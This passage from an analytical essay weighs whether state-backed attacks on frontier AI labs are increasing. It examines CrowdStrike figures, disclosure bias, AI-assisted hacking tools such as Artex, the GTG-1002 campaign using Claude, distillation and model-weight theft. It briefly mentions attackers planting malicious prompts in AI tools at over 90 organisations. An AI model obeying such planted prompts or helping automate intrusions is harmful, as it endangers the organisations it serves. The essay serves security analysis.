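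The 58.5 percent is a share, so it can't show whether attacks are growing. According to TechInformed (2026), the report covers hardware, software, semiconductor and IT services companies, of which frontier labs are a tiny minority. CrowdStrike also left out a North Korean group it calls Famous Chollima, whose members get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. The group was so active that including it would have distorted the results.

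Famous Chollima accounted for 47 percent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions at technology companies, in which a person works by hand inside the victim's systems. China's 58.5 percent share excludes the group. Including it would lower that share to about 31 percent, if both percentages count similar events. Famous Chollima mainly seeks money for the North Korean government, so a large part of the state activity against technology companies has little to do with stealing AI.

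China's 58.5 percent may also come from a small number of intrusions. North Korea's other groups had 22 percent, Iran 14.6 percent and Russia 4.9 percent. As few as 41 intrusions would produce these shares: 24 by China, nine by North Korea's other groups, six by Iran and two by Russia. CrowdStrike may have counted many more, but a reader can't tell from the percentages.

#### The 4 percent rise

The strongest evidence against a general surge also comes from CrowdStrike. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that intrusions rose by only about 4 percent in the year to June 2026, after a 27 percent rise the year before. In the technology industry they rose by 5 percent. CrowdStrike used to count only interactive intrusions but now includes automated attacks too. If it didn't adjust the previous year's total to match, the true rise was even smaller.

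CrowdStrike says attackers are putting more effort into each campaign, so this plateau doesn't mean they have lost interest. If that's right, the number of attacks isn't a good measure of the danger, even in the years when it rose sharply. In its press release for the report, CrowdStrike (2026) left out the 4 percent figure and featured faster-growing numbers, such as a 171 percent rise in criminal activity aimed at cloud systems. A reader who sees only the announcements will therefore get an exaggerated idea of the trend.

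Chinese espionage or attacks on AI labs could still be rising without a visible change in the total for all attackers. If labs accounted for 1 percent of intrusions at technology companies, attacks on them could triple and raise the industry's total by only 2 percent.

### Why reports can rise when attacks don't

Reports of attacks can increase because victims have become better at noticing them. CrowdStrike partly attributes the rise in cloud attacks it identified in 2025 to its own searches. It also tracks more than 150 clusters of malicious activity that it hasn't yet assigned to a named group. If its analysts connect one of these to China, later attacks by the same people will count as Chinese. Labs will also find more hidden recorders if they start searching for them.

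Companies may also be disclosing more of what they find. OpenAI kept the 2023 breach from the public but announced the Axios incident in 2026, despite finding no confirmed loss. But the public learned of the 2023 breach more than a year later, so some attacks from 2026 are probably still unknown.

Total attempts can also rise because there are more labs to attack. If five labs each face four attempts a year, the total is 20. With eight labs it is 32, a 60 percent increase, although no lab faces more attempts than before.

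Finally, people may be counting more kinds of activity as attacks on AI. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) discusses CrowdStrike's intrusion figures together with the White House memo on distillation, which doesn't require an intrusion. CrowdStrike's statement that AI "has become a target" refers to incidents such as attackers planting malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations. Those organisations were using AI, and most organisations that do so are not frontier labs.

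The effect of disclosure alone can be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that labs face 20 state-backed attempts in a year and that 5 percent become public. The public hears of one. Some years later it hears of five, and there are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Attempts | Share made public | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| More disclosure, same number of attacks | 20 | 25% | 5 |
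| More attacks, same disclosure | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| More of both | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Fewer attacks, much more disclosure | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell whether attacks have stayed the same, increased fivefold or halved. Chance makes this harder. If there are 20 attempts a year and each has an independent 5 percent chance of becoming public, the public will hear of none in about 36 percent of years and of three or more in about 8 percent. A quiet year followed by a busy one may therefore be due to chance alone.

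### Is the motive growing?

The claim that "attacks are growing" often combines separate claims about motive, means and the number of attacks. The case that China's motive, at least, has grown is fairly strong. Models have become more useful to governments as they have improved at hacking, and the NSA now considers some of the labs' discoveries a threat to encryption. The labs and the US government have also made it harder for Chinese users to access the models legally, which makes other ways of getting access more attractive.

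One reason for doubt is that Chinese developers are only months behind and can already get some of the benefit through distillation. But that wouldn't help an intelligence service that wanted an unreleased result or a lab's plans.

Most of this evidence concerns what China stands to gain, and we know much less about what its intelligence services have been told to collect. A stronger motive also doesn't necessarily produce more attacks, since a government might respond by carrying out a few operations more carefully.

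### Are attackers' means growing?

There is better evidence that attackers are becoming more capable. On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several government agencies. The networks included sensitive ones used by the CIA and the FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Artex automates attacks, so its users can hit many organisations in quick succession.

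Artex floods a target with attempts to exploit known software flaws that the target hasn't fixed. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that a Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and that hackers then repurposed it. In the same week as the Times report, CISA warned that it was seeing attackers use Artex and similar tools more often, and said these tools increased "the speed and scale of intrusions".

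The Times didn't establish how far the hackers had got, or whether they were doing more than the opportunistic probing seen in earlier Chinese campaigns. But officials and specialists thought it unusual to see so many intrusions at once. The Chinese embassy denied the accusation. A private engineer released the tool, so finding it on a network doesn't show that a government was responsible.

The Artex case is evidence of what attackers can do, but the reported victims were government agencies rather than labs. It still suggests which weaknesses labs should worry about. A tool that rapidly tries known flaws is most dangerous to an organisation that fixes most of its machines quickly but misses a few, as OpenAI did with two employees' devices before the TanStack attack.

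Artex is one of several examples. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that the security firm Volexity had seen Chinese state-backed hackers use AI in the summer of 2025 to choose targets and write phishing emails and malware. It also reports that hackers linked to the Russian government used a model to write instructions for malware during an attack on Ukraine. CrowdStrike says that in 2026 two Chinese groups launched attacks within 24 hours of the disclosure of a serious flaw in a web application.

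More capable tools don't guarantee more successful attacks. In the GTG-1002 campaign, attackers used Claude against about 30 targets, but Mint reports that no more than four of the intrusions succeeded. Defenders have the same technology, and Homeland Security Newswire notes that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 flaws in Firefox in a single evaluation. But defenders still have to install every important fix, because an attacker can get in through one flaw they missed.

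Anthropic told reporters that it had linked GTG-1002 to China through the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues. Independent agencies hadn't confirmed the link when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). Even if the hackers worked for someone else, the campaign would still show that AI can do much of the work of an attack.

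### Are attacks on labs growing?

No public data series directly measures state-backed attacks on frontier AI labs. The nearest substitute is CrowdStrike's figure for technology companies. If attacks on labs had grown at the same rate in the year to June 2026, 20 attempts would have become 21. However, labs are unusual technology companies, and attacks on them may have grown much faster.

Officials' warnings don't show whether attacks are growing, because neither the FBI director in 2024 nor the Director of National Intelligence in 2026 said how many attempts there had been. The labs have responded by hiring intelligence specialists and tightening their security, but this could reflect growing concern as easily as a growing number of attacks.

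Distillation is the only activity aimed at labs for which large numbers are public. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved roughly ten times as many exchanges with Claude as those it had disclosed in February. Distillation probably increased, but the true growth rate is uncertain because the later campaigns may have lasted longer and Anthropic may have become better at finding them. On the public evidence, though, distillation doesn't count as a state-backed attack, and we can infer little from its growth about break-ins or spies.

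It is more likely than not that state-backed attempts on labs have increased since 2023, because labs have more to steal and attackers have better tools. This is an inference, because the known cases don't show an increase. CrowdStrike's latest figures are also a reason not to assume that any increase has been dramatic.

### The claim that labs are "completely penetrated"

Joshua Steinman, a former White House cyber official, goes much further and has bet that OpenAI is "completely penetrated". In 2025, the Harris brothers made a similar claim about all the leading labs. As a former official, Steinman may have good reasons for his belief, but his bet shows only how confident he is.

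It is also unclear what would settle the bet, because "completely penetrated" could mean that a foreign service has one informant at the company, that it reads the staff's messages, or that it can copy the weights whenever it likes. Evidence of an informant would be much weaker evidence that the service can copy the weights.

Only a few thefts of model weights are publicly known, as Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation. RAND didn't attribute the leaks it listed in 2024 to any state.

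This record can't prove Steinman wrong, since a theft could have gone undetected or undisclosed.

The distillation campaigns are a better reason for doubt. Chinese companies went to great trouble to collect Claude's answers, and they would have had little need to if their government had stolen the model and given it to them. However, an intelligence service might keep a stolen model to itself, because sharing it with companies would risk exposing the theft. The campaigns are therefore evidence that Chinese developers are not freely using stolen American weights, though spies could still have some.

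Security assessments can't settle the question either. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments behind the Financial Times story of 4 December without access to Anthropic's systems. An outside expert can often tell that a company would struggle to keep out a foreign government, but someone has to examine the company's records to find out whether a government has already got in.

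### Ro Khanna's request for a count

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked for those records on 30 September 2026. He wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). According to Alper, Khanna requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and asked what the companies were doing to prevent it.

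Khanna warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model. He thought a hostile non-state group with such a model might be even more dangerous and could put all of humanity at risk.

The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and none appears to have published an answer by early December. They may have replied privately, with good reason, because attackers could use a detailed public list of failed attempts to learn which ones a lab had noticed. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Khanna may soon be better able to press for answers.

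Khanna asked about weights, so even complete answers would leave out most of what is in this section's table. They would not cover Ding's documents, the recordings at OpenAI or the distillation campaigns. They might also leave out SweetSpecter's emails, unless OpenAI believed the group was after its weights.

The companies would also need to agree on what counts as an attempt. CrowdStrike's systems produce more than 14 million possible signs of an intrusion every day, but the company sends its customers only about 36,000 alerts a year. A lab could report millions of attempts if it counted every suspicious connection, or none if it counted only confirmed intruders. To measure growth, Khanna would need each lab to count the same kind of event in the same way for several years, and to say when it had improved its detection.
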